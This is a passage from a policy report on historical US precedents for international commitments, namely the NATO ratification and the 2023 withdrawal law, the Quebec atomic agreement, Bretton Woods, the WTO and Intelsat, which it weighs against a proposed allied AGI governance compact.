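Robert Taft of Ohio, a leading Republican, voted for the UN Charter but opposed the North Atlantic Treaty because he thought it carried "an obligation to assist in arming at our expense the nations of Western Europe". The administration was then preparing a military aid programme. Acheson asked senators to consider it separately from the treaty, though he admitted that it was directly related to Article 3.

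Taft's argument had some merit. According to the Congressional Research Service, some European governments looked to American weapons as a sign of commitment because senators had weakened Article 5. The United States kept its freedom to decide whether to fight, and some of its military aid made up for the weaker commitment. Taft also feared that arming Europe would make war more likely. He would have preferred a warning to the Soviet Union on the model of the Monroe Doctrine. The United States could have withdrawn such a warning whenever it liked, so it would have placed almost no limit on American sovereignty, but the Europeans could not have relied on it.

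Opponents proposed three reservations on the day of the final vote.

| Proposed reservation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 commits no ally to supply arms to another (Wherry, Taft and Watkins) | 21 | 74 |
| The United States has no duty to assist unless Congress authorises it by joint resolution (Watkins) | 11 | 84 |
| Article 5 does not oblige Congress to declare war or authorise the use of force (Watkins) | 8 | 87 |

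The proposal to require a joint resolution closely resembled Lodge's reservation to Article 10, which most senators had supported in 1920. The proposal on declaring war won even less support, although it restated Acheson's testimony and the committee's report. Most of its 87 opponents probably accepted that Congress kept its power over war, but thought the reservation unnecessary and worried that it would make the American promise look weak. Connally had just read out a letter from Acheson urging the Senate to reject all reservations. The proposal on arms probably did best because it concerned a real cost that Congress would soon have to meet.

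Senators have kept to this position. In 2022, when Finland and Sweden were joining NATO, Rand Paul of Kentucky proposed an amendment about Article 5 and Congress's power to declare war. The Senate rejected it 87 to 10, according to FDD (2022), and Mitt Romney of Utah argued that Article 11 made it unnecessary.

### A changed world or a light obligation?

One explanation for the two votes is that war and the Soviet threat had persuaded senators to accept real limits on American freedom. The best evidence is the Senate's changed response to the World Court. The Charter included the statute of the court's successor, the International Court of Justice. Joining the new court, like joining the old one, did not oblige the United States to accept any particular case. The obligation had hardly changed since the defeat of 1935, but only two senators voted against the Charter. The comparison isn't perfect,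 because senators in 1945 could not reject the court without rejecting the UN as well. But Wilson had tied the League to the peace treaty in the same way, and the Senate had still rejected it. Milton Young, the other senator from North Dakota, explained his vote for the Charter by pointing to more than thirty million dead and wounded.

The other explanation is that senators gave up very little. After the 1949 vote, Connally said American rights were "amply protected", according to Papers Past's *Atlantic Pact Is Ratified by the U.S. Senate; Big Majority*. Even with Berlin under blockade, senators had refused the firm guarantee the Europeans wanted. When the Senate agreed in 1946 to let the new International Court of Justice hear some cases without fresh American consent, it excluded domestic matters. At Connally's urging, it also let the United States decide which matters were domestic, a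 right Lodge had asked for in 1919.

The League treaty with Lodge's reservations imposed a lighter obligation on the United States than Article 5 does, and it still failed, so a light obligation was clearly not enough by itself. Changes in the world since then probably explain why most senators wanted an alliance, and the treaty's wording explains why so few opposed it. It is harder to judge whether the Senate would have rejected an automatic duty to fight. Rejection would have required 19 of the treaty's 82 supporters to vote against it, which seems possible given how strongly the committee felt about Congress's war powers.

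The presidents' behaviour also helped the treaties pass. Wilson had told Democrats to vote against the Treaty of Versailles if it carried the Senate's conditions. Roosevelt and Truman let senators put their conditions into the text, so Truman never had to choose between accepting a reservation and losing the vote.

The commitment soon grew beyond what senators had approved. At the 1949 hearings Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa asked whether the United States would have to keep large numbers of troops in Europe, and Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". After the Korean War began, Truman sent them anyway. The Senate endorsed his decision in April 1951 by 69 to 21, but cautioned him against sending more without its approval. From then on a Soviet attack on Western Europe would almost certainly have killed American soldiers. Congress could still legally have chosen a mild response, but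 political pressure of the kind Borah had warned about in 1919 would have made that very difficult.

By 1952 some senators were treating new commitments almost as routine. In a voice vote that January, the only six senators in the chamber approved the entry of Greece and Turkey into NATO. The Senate then reconsidered, asked Truman to send the agreement back, and approved it again by 73 to 2.

### The 2023 law against leaving NATO

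The North Atlantic Treaty lets an ally leave, but the US Constitution does not specify who makes that decision for the United States, and presidents have often ended other treaties on their own. In 2023 Congress passed the first law forbidding a president to do so. Section 1250A of the annual defence act, sponsored by the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio, bars the president from suspending or ending American membership of NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bans spending money on a withdrawal.

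In April 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO because allies had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with the alliance. As of early October, no president had tested the law.

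Trump's lawyers could cite the Justice Department's 2020 conclusion that only the president can decide to leave a treaty and that Congress may not interfere. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) finds no Supreme Court ruling that settles the matter. Judges usually view a president's power as weakest when he defies a statute, so the law would help a challenger. Finding someone with the right to sue could be harder. Lawfare notes that Congress dropped a clause that would have authorised a lawsuit in advance. Lawyers and scholars at a July meeting, summarised in Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), suggested several possible plaintiffs, including the few Americans whom NATO employs directly, contractors, and one chamber of Congress. A bolder suggestion was a suit by 34 senators, on the theory that a group large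 enough to block a treaty should also be able to block an exit.

In September, Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced another bill, the NATO Shield Act. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, reports that it would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and end any move to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

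A president could also stay in NATO and do very little for it. Participants at the Brookings meeting pointed out that the treaty requires the United States to do little, so a government could obey a court order to remain a member and still severely weaken the alliance. This is largely because of the flexible wording that senators wanted in 1949. Congress can prevent some of this by attaching conditions to funding, but those conditions last only as long as the funding does. In September 2026 the Pentagon was considering withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). Congress had set a minimum of 76,000, but had attached it to funds for a fiscal year that ended on 30 September.

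## The Quebec Agreement, a secret British veto over the atomic bomb

While Franklin Roosevelt was preparing Congress for the United Nations, he kept secret an agreement with Britain to build the atomic bomb together. He and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had signed it at a conference in Quebec on 19 August 1943. It gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb against any other country, which lasted less than four and a half years. The agreement is the closest precedent for giving an ally a say over a decisive American technology.

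### The terms of August 1943

In the summer of 1941 British research on the bomb was ahead of American research, and that October Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. The British hesitated, partly because they doubted American security. By the end of 1942 the American project had overtaken theirs, and American officials had stopped sharing most of what they learned. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the exchange, and British officials wrote the first draft of an agreement. According to the preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, building a second set of large plants across the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Britain would therefore depend on American plants.

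The two leaders settled five main points:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against third parties "without each other's consent".
- Neither would pass information about it to third parties without mutual consent.
- The president would decide what share Britain could have in the industrial and commercial benefits after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair.
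- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work. Scientists in the same field would share their research fully, but the committee had to approve any exchange about the design and running of large plants.

The veto was formally mutual, but in practice it restrained only the United States because Britain had no bomb. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, later told senators that the British had feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe, according to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense*. The commercial clause favoured the United States because it let the president decide the future of Britain's nuclear industry.

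Britain consented to the bombing of Japan on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test of the bomb. Britain never refused consent, so nobody found out whether an American president would have accepted a refusal.

### What Congress knew

Roosevelt made the Quebec Agreement as a sole executive agreement and never sent it to the Senate. R. Gordon Arneson, who worked on atomic policy at the War and State Departments, recalled in Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990) that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, needed money for a project he could not explain in public. Stimson therefore briefed three or four congressional leaders, who promised to say nothing. He does not seem to have told them about the veto. Congress learned of the agreement only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Ursula Kuczynski, a Soviet spy in Britain, had reported details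 of it to Moscow sixteen days after the signing.

Secrecy was a good reason to avoid a Senate floor debate, which would have revealed the bomb project, but a much weaker reason to hide the veto from leaders who already knew about the project.

As commander in chief, Roosevelt could choose not to use a weapon, so a wartime promise to seek British consent was fairly easy to defend. But the promise had no end date, and the agreement also covered commerce after the war. Arneson told Johnson that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American weapons research, worried that Roosevelt had exceeded his war powers. Arneson described the agreement as binding only on its signatories. The British government disagreed and kept relying on it after Roosevelt died and Churchill lost office. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities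 of the United States*, lists the agreement as in force from the day it was signed.

In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed to continue "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat. The collaboration would last until both governments chose to end it, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for atomic work. Arneson recalled that a naval officer misfiled the only American copy of the Quebec Agreement because he thought the phrase meant torpedo tubes, so officials had to get another from the British. Arneson was probably thinking of the Hyde Park paper, because he said Stimson had known nothing of the lost document, and Stimson had chaired the committee created at Quebec since September 1943.

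### The 1946 act cuts Britain off

In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Nobody had consulted the Senate. According to Johnson, Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg walked out after Truman read a public declaration from the same talks, refusing to stay for photographs.

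The three governments then tried and failed to replace the Quebec Agreement, as Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their international agreements for publication, and American officials feared that a published three-country deal would damage talks on international control of the bomb. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans replied that such minutes would still change the Quebec Agreement, so the United States would have to report them.

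The Americans also doubted that it was wise to help Britain build the plutonium reactors it had announced, because the country was so exposed to attack. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and had earned the information it needed to restart them. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain to build plants.

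Congress settled the matter with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law on 1 August. Its first section states that the bomb's military importance was evident, but that the social effects of civilian atomic energy could not yet be determined. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of both houses to oversee it. It also strictly controlled data about weapons and the production of their materials, and barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Arneson told Johnson that the act "essentially precluded any exchange that really mattered".

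Most of the lawmakers who passed the act did not know they were overriding a promise to Britain. By Churchill's account, Senator Brien McMahon, the act's main sponsor, told him in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the act if it had known of the agreement. McMahon may have been speaking partly out of courtesy, given how senators had reacted to the veto. But Britain could not ask Congress to honour an agreement that both governments were hiding from it.

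### Two senators and the Marshall Plan

Britain had now lost the information but formally still had the veto. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, told the joint committee about the Quebec Agreement on 12 May 1947. Arneson recalled an angry outburst and several members walking out, though he was working for the American delegation to the UN and presumably heard this from others. Two days later, Acheson (1947), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, called the session successful. But his telegram dealt with uranium from the Belgian Congo and didn't mention the veto, so it is weak evidence that members took the news calmly.

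Uranium gave Britain some bargaining power. Britain and the United States had divided new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain was storing ore it could not yet use while American plants ran short. By late 1947, Britain had more than 3,000 tons in stock.

That November, Vandenberg, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the joint committee, raised the veto with Lovett and James Forrestal, the secretary of defense. Lovett said his first objective was "scrapping" that part of the Quebec Agreement. The senators were also considering the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe. Vandenberg told Lovett that he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks did not achieve their objectives, according to a note attached to Forrestal's memorandum.

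Britain badly needed the aid. On 5 December Lovett reviewed his plans with the joint committee, and it approved them. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947), Lovett then explained that the talks were urgent because the issue might otherwise enter the debate on aid. He said much the same to British and Canadian representatives on 10 December, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). The British therefore knew that Congress might connect the issue to aid, whether or not they had heard about Vandenberg's warning.

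The three governments reached their new arrangement on 7 January 1948, and the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948* (1976) prints the text. The arrangement declared earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with four exceptions covering patents, the joint purchase of uranium, letters about Brazil and the public declaration of 1945. The Quebec Agreement was not among the exceptions, so the British veto and the president's power over British industry both ended. The governments now had to consult one another before giving secrets to other countries, but no longer needed consent.

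The United States also got all the Congo's ore for two years and access to part of the British stockpile. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Vandenberg said Lovett had obtained more than he had thought possible.

The American, British and Canadian representatives each said that their government intended to proceed on the basis of the text, and the committee recorded this in its minutes instead of in a treaty or formal agreement. The Americans had rejected a very similar method in 1946. The UN talks had since stalled, which weakened one of their objections, but the Americans also now wanted the result. Lovett's *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948), a draft of remarks to the joint committee, reported legal advice that such an informal, interim arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

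Another secret executive arrangement thus replaced the Quebec Agreement, again without a Senate vote. But unlike Roosevelt, Lovett had consulted the few members of Congress most able to obstruct him, and they wanted what he was negotiating.

### From a veto to a spoken promise

Britain gained less information than it had hoped. When American officials confirmed in 1948 that Britain was working on its own bomb, they kept to the nine agreed areas and decided not to propose any more. They would consider a British request only after consulting congressional committees, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). Arneson told Johnson that Hickenlooper and McMahon were furious when an American scientist planned to discuss plutonium metallurgy in England, although it was one of the agreed subjects. The Atomic Energy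 Commission stopped him. Hopes for a broader agreement ended in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

Later that year, during the Korean War, Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb against China. Attlee flew to Washington. On 7 December Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but declined to put the promise in writing, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* (Jessup and Arneson, 1950) records that Lovett then reminded Truman's advisers how strongly Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to the old veto. The public statement left out the promise to consult, and American officials asked the British to delete it from their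 minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

Truman's promise was far weaker than Roosevelt's, since he could have consulted Attlee and then ignored him. But his officials thought even this promise was too great a commitment to have on record, nearly three years after the veto had ended.

Britain later got a narrower say, which covered only the British airfields that American bombers were using. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill, who was prime minister again, announced that using those bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. The United States could still launch bombers from elsewhere.

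### The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement

Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act slowly. An amendment in 1951 mainly helped cooperation with Canada, and another in 1954 let officials tell NATO allies about the general characteristics of weapons and their place in war plans. Britain tested its first atomic bomb between the two amendments, in October 1952. Churchill read the Quebec Agreement to the House of Commons in April 1954, three years after Truman refused to let him publish it.

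On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared that their country was falling behind. Three weeks later President Dwight Eisenhower promised the new British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to amend the act. On 8 November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb.

Congress passed the amendments in the summer of 1958. They allowed the United States to share information on weapon design, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain qualified. The president also had to submit any agreement to Congress, which could block it by a resolution of both houses. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize", on 3 July. Congress did not block it, and it took effect on 4 August.

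Eisenhower probably made his promise when he did because of Sputnik, since Britain had not yet successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. After that test, Congress could accept sharing with Britain because helping a country that already had the weapon created fewer new risks, and British scientists now had designs worth seeing.

| | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Arrangement of January 1948 | Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 |
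|---|---|---|---|
| American use of the bomb | Needs British consent | No British veto | No British veto |
| Technical information | Full exchange of research, less on plants | Nine areas, within American law | Weapon design, submarine reactors and military planning |
| Britain's civil nuclear industry | Subject to terms set by the president | No such limit | No such limit |
| Role of Congress | None | Officials consulted the joint committee | A law authorised the agreement, and Congress could block it |
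| Public? | No, until 1954 | No | Yes |

The 1958 agreement is still in force. In 1959 the governments amended it to allow transfers of nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts. They had to renew this provision periodically, and each extension went before Congress, until they removed its expiry date in 2024. The agreement has lasted partly because it limits American freedom of action very little. It also rests on a statute, so later presidents did not have to rediscover or defend a private promise.

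### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Roosevelt could keep his promise secret because the whole project was secret. An allied AGI compact would need public money, and its rules would bind well-known companies, so Congress would have to know about it. This would remove one weakness of the Quebec Agreement, but it would also expose an allied veto to open debate, and the senators of 1947 gave little reason to think that Congress would welcome one. Their reaction is not conclusive evidence, because they discovered the veto and the secrecy at the same time. But in 1958, when Congress was fully informed, the country was alarmed and Britain was its closest ally, Britain still got no veto over American use of nuclear weapons.

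The Quebec Agreement gave a veto to one foreign government, Britain. Under Forethought's draft, it would take four allies to block a decision Washington wanted. Senators might find this easier to accept than a single foreign veto, but they might just as easily dislike having to win over five governments instead of one.

A bigger difference is that the American government owned the bombs, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI. Only the president could order the bombs' use, so Roosevelt's promise mainly restricted his own office. Customers use AI for ordinary work, so a rule requiring allied consent for "use" would be unworkable unless it covered only certain acts, such as training a new model or deploying it for war. A president could also hardly impose such a rule on companies by making a private promise to an ally.

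Britain gave up its own wartime project in return for a promise of collaboration, but within three years of the signing an American law ended that collaboration. Britain regained full cooperation only after spending more than a decade building the weapons itself. For the allies, this is the most worrying part of the story, because the founders in Forethought's draft would make a similar sacrifice by accepting its ban on outside training. Allies may therefore want a safeguard they can operate themselves, such as the shut-off switches that some AGI proposals would give them.

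## Organisations the United States joined by ordinary law

The 1958 agreement with Britain rested on a statute, and so does American membership of several large international organisations. The United States joined the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank by ordinary law in 1945, the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) at the start of 1995. Each membership limited what the country could do afterwards. Each law passed the Senate with more than two thirds of the votes, so a lack of support for a treaty does not seem to explain why presidents chose legislation.

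| Law | House vote on passage | Senate vote on passage | Share of voting senators in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods Agreements Act, 1945 | 345 to 18 | 61 to 16 | 79% |
| Communications Satellite Act, 1962 | 354 to 9 | 66 to 11 | 86% |
| Uruguay Round Agreements Act, 1994 | 288 to 146 | 76 to 24 | 76% |

These totals don't prove that treaties would have passed. Some senators probably voted for a bill because it was going to pass anyway, and 34 senators would have had much more power to demand reservations to a treaty. Still, no president seems to have used a statute to join any of these organisations against the wishes of a third of the Senate.

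### Bretton Woods and the trade organisation Congress never approved

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the IMF and the World Bank. IMF members would keep their exchange rates fixed. Any member, including the United States, would need the Fund's agreement to move its currency more than 10 percent from its original value.

The United States accepted this partly because members that paid in more had more votes. Each member of the IMF had 250 votes, plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the amount it paid in. The planned American quota of $2.75 billion gave the United States about 28 percent of the votes. Other members could outvote it on most questions, but changing the quotas required four fifths of the votes, so the United States could veto any change to them.

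Congress also kept some decisions for itself. Under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act, the president needed a new law before accepting a larger quota, an amendment to the IMF's rules or a change in the dollar's official value. William Borah had complained in 1919 that a single American delegate could commit the country in the League's Council. The 1945 act removed much of that danger by limiting what the American delegate to the IMF could accept.

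The International Trade Organization (ITO) failed to win approval from Congress even by the legislative route. Fifty-three countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948. The charter gave each member one vote and covered employment, cartels and foreign investment as well as tariffs. Harry Truman asked Congress to approve it by joint resolution in 1949. A House committee held hearings the next spring but never sent the resolution to the floor, and the administration gave up in December 1950.

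Protectionists opposed the ITO, and so did many business groups that favoured freer trade, because they thought its charter had too many exceptions and protected investors badly. The League had also faced opponents whose reasons conflicted. Needing only a simple majority did not help Truman, because a committee can ignore a bill as easily as a treaty.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a smaller arrangement, took the ITO's place. It had applied provisionally since January 1948, under tariff-cutting powers that Congress had already given the president. For years Congress added a clause to its trade laws stating that they implied neither approval nor disapproval of GATT, but the United States stayed in the agreement for 47 years.

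### The WTO's binding rulings

Under GATT, a panel of experts could find that a country had broken the rules, but the finding took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. Under the WTO, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and the losing side can appeal only to a standing Appellate Body. The United States therefore gave up its veto over rulings against itself, a veto it had kept in the UN Security Council.

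The rulings have limited force because the WTO cannot strike down an American law or fine the government. If Congress keeps a law that breaks the rules, the United States can offer compensation, and if that fails, the country that won the case may raise its tariffs on American goods up to an approved amount. After Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies, the United States paid it about $147 million a year from 2010 instead of ending the subsidies at once. Congress also wrote into the 1994 act that American law prevails wherever it conflicts with the WTO agreements.

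Bill Clinton submitted the agreements under a "fast track" law, which provided for a vote without amendments and with limited debate, so senators could not add reservations or filibuster. But the tariff cuts would reduce revenue, and budget rules required 60 votes to waive an objection on that ground. The waiver passed by 68 to 32 on 1 December 1994, when a treaty would have needed 67 votes. The act then passed with 76 votes.

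Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, had withheld his support until a week before the vote. His party had just won control of both houses, and some conservatives were calling the WTO a threat to American sovereignty. Clinton agreed to back a review commission of five federal appeals judges. They would examine each final WTO ruling against the United States and decide whether the WTO panel had, for instance, exceeded its authority or acted arbitrarily. If they found such faults in three rulings within five years, any member of Congress could force consideration of a resolution to leave the WTO.

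Congress never created the commission, although Dole introduced a bill for it in 1995, but the promise of one had already won votes. The 1994 act did include a simpler safeguard, which lets members of Congress seek a vote on withdrawal every five years. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

Dissatisfaction with the rulings later led the United States to block new appointments to the Appellate Body, which successive administrations accused of inventing obligations. From December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing country could stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Blocking appointments required no vote in Congress. In 1994 legislators had argued about how the United States might leave the organisation, but had paid much less attention to how a president might weaken it from inside.

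### Whether the WTO needed a treaty

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, told senators in 1994 that the WTO agreement had to go to the Senate as a treaty. He argued that the Constitution sets out one procedure for treaties, and that the two-thirds rule would be pointless if presidents could avoid it whenever they liked. Tribe accepted that some agreements could rest on statutes, but argued that this one needed the Senate's consent as a treaty because the WTO could judge state laws as well as federal ones, and the states have equal votes in the Senate.

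Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, two other law professors, defended the statute in a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review. They largely conceded that the framers had meant major agreements to go through the Senate. But they argued that the rule changed in the 1940s, when the public blamed the Senate for the defeat of the League and feared that it would wreck the next peace too. In May 1945 the House voted 288 to 88 for a constitutional amendment that would have let simple majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never took it up, but two months later it accepted Bretton Woods as an ordinary law. Ackerman and Golove thought that senators had given up their monopoly in practice to avoid an amendment that would formally end it.

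Tribe replied that the Constitution has its own procedure for amendments and that this amendment had failed. This is a strong objection to Ackerman and Golove's theory of how constitutions change, but a weaker one to the practice of joining by statute, which doesn't depend on their theory. Congress has its own power to regulate foreign commerce, and the Justice Department relied partly on that power when it advised Clinton that a statute was enough. The appeals court that heard the NAFTA case in 2001 refused to decide the question, so the best argument for the statutory route is half a century of use. That argument is strongest for trade and finance, which account for nearly all of that use.

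### Intelsat begins with an American law

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's draft AGI compact, ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Congress voted in 1962, before negotiations over Intelsat had started, whereas its 1994 vote on the WTO was on a finished agreement.

John F. Kennedy called for a global satellite system in 1961. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes two further motives. American officials wanted to reach developing countries before they turned to communism, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would serve mainly rich countries. Nobody abroad had pressed the United States to share the project.

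In August 1962, Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act*. The act made it American policy to establish a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", with a private corporation, Comsat, representing the United States. Telephone companies and the public each held half of Comsat's shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The president was also to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and make sure that other countries could take part.

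The Senate passed the act by 66 to 11, but only after ending a filibuster by a group of liberal Democrats, who objected mainly to handing a technology developed with public money to a private company. A participant interviewed for the COMSAT History Project recalled that the filibuster was also about whether the bill protected American foreign policy interests well enough. Ending a debate at the time took two thirds of the senators voting, so the bill's supporters needed a two-thirds vote even though they were not seeking a treaty. They won it by 63 to 27, the first time the Senate had voted to end a debate since 1927.

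The 1962 act contained nothing about voting shares, a governing committee or a promise to avoid rival systems, all of which government negotiators settled later. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, nevertheless trace the authority for both Intelsat agreements, signed in 1964 and 1971, directly to the act. They classify the result as a congressional-executive agreement because Congress had approved the project before the organisation existed. Rein had been a State Department official when the second agreement was made, and both lawyers were arguing that the United States owed Intelsat protection, so they had reason to stress the agreements' legal weight. But a federal appeals court took a similar view in 1988, when it referred to the "Intelsat Treaty" and cancelled a licence for a competing service to Jamaica.

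### How the votes worked from 1964

The United States negotiated with a small group of rich allies and left out the UN, where it expected demands for one vote per country. According to Forethought, the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. Nineteen countries received founding quotas, which set their votes and their share of the costs, which were initially estimated at $200 million. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic and favoured the United States.

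Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. The share is 61.0 percent in the quotas printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) and in *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the American Journal of International Law. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of 61.0, or about 50.6 percent. A starting share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to just below half.

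Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a simple majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions, so the United States could win a vote alone. However, a quorum required the attendance of other members with at least 8.5 votes. Decisions on fourteen listed matters required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. These matters included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, the prices charged to users and Comsat's fee for managing the system.

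At the founding quotas, the other members had 39 votes, and they needed to withhold more than 26.5 to block any of the fourteen matters against American wishes. The European members had 30.5, so they could do it if they stayed together. But if the committee had not decided after 60 days, some of these matters needed only the American votes plus 8.5. These were launches and particular contracts and budget items for the first satellites, as well as the choice of satellite for global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes. The Europeans could therefore delay the project, but could not stop it if those three countries sided with Washington.

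This protection for the United States weakened as new members joined. The quotas of Canada, Australia and Japan shrank, and their combined votes dropped below 8.5, so the American government would need at least one more partner. In practice, Forethought reports, members made most decisions unanimously, though each presumably knew how a vote would have gone.

The agreement allowed no reservations, except that a government could sign subject to later approval at home. If the president had sent it to the Senate as a treaty, senators could not have exempted the United States from any clause without reopening the talks. But any member could leave with three months' notice, provided it paid what it owed.

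### The 40 percent cap

The allies accepted American control in 1964 because it was temporary. The first agreement committed all members to negotiate a permanent one, under which every government could help set general policy. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink and the later terms to be worse for the United States. Forethought argues that American officials willingly accepted worse later terms in return for early control, because they cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite.

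Talks on the permanent agreement ran from 1969 to 1971. The agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much their country used the satellites, and the board divided any excess equally among the other governors. Comsat also lost the management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

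| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61.0%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5, or plus 8.5 for some matters after 60 days | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could the United States decide alone? | Yes, on ordinary questions | No |
| Could the United States block alone? | Yes | No |

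With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could stop its opponents from reaching two thirds. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the board's roughly twenty governors supported it, whatever their voting shares. So the United States needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision. Each country also had one vote in a separate assembly, but the assembly's powers over the business were mostly advisory.

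The United States could have refused these terms. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until a replacement took effect, which required approval by members with two thirds of the quotas, and the United States held more than half. Its negotiators accepted the loss of both its majority and its veto under the authority of a law that Congress had passed nine years earlier without discussing voting at all. This is probably the largest transfer of control in any of these cases.

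### Competition and the end of Intelsat

Intelsat also limited competition. Members of the interim organisation agreed not to authorise rival systems. The Europeans wanted a regional system of their own, so the 1971 agreement relaxed this restriction. A member planning such a system still had to consult the others and avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the assembly's findings on these plans were not binding.

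American policy changed before the agreement did. In 1984 Ronald Reagan decided that private satellites competing with Intelsat were in the national interest, as long as they did not connect to the public telephone network. Officials calculated that this restriction would protect 90 percent of Intelsat's revenue. The next year Congress endorsed Reagan's conditions and repeated its support for Intelsat. Rein and Frank doubted that the policy fitted the 1962 act, because it was meant to bring about the price competition that the act had been designed to prevent.

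*Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) reports that by 2000 Intelsat owned only nineteen of the more than 200 commercial satellites in the same kind of orbit. That year Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat's privatisation. Congress could not dissolve an organisation of more than 140 countries, but it could restrict Intelsat's access to the American market. By then, many developed countries also wanted a sale. Private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005. Katkin writes that poor countries with no other international service were alarmed, and a small treaty organisation survived to make sure the new owners kept serving them.

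American market power made the United States an attractive partner in Intelsat in 1964, and it later let Congress set the terms on which the partnership ended. Allies that rely on such an organisation therefore depend on continued American interest in it, even after they gain most of the votes.

### The Treaty Powers Resolution

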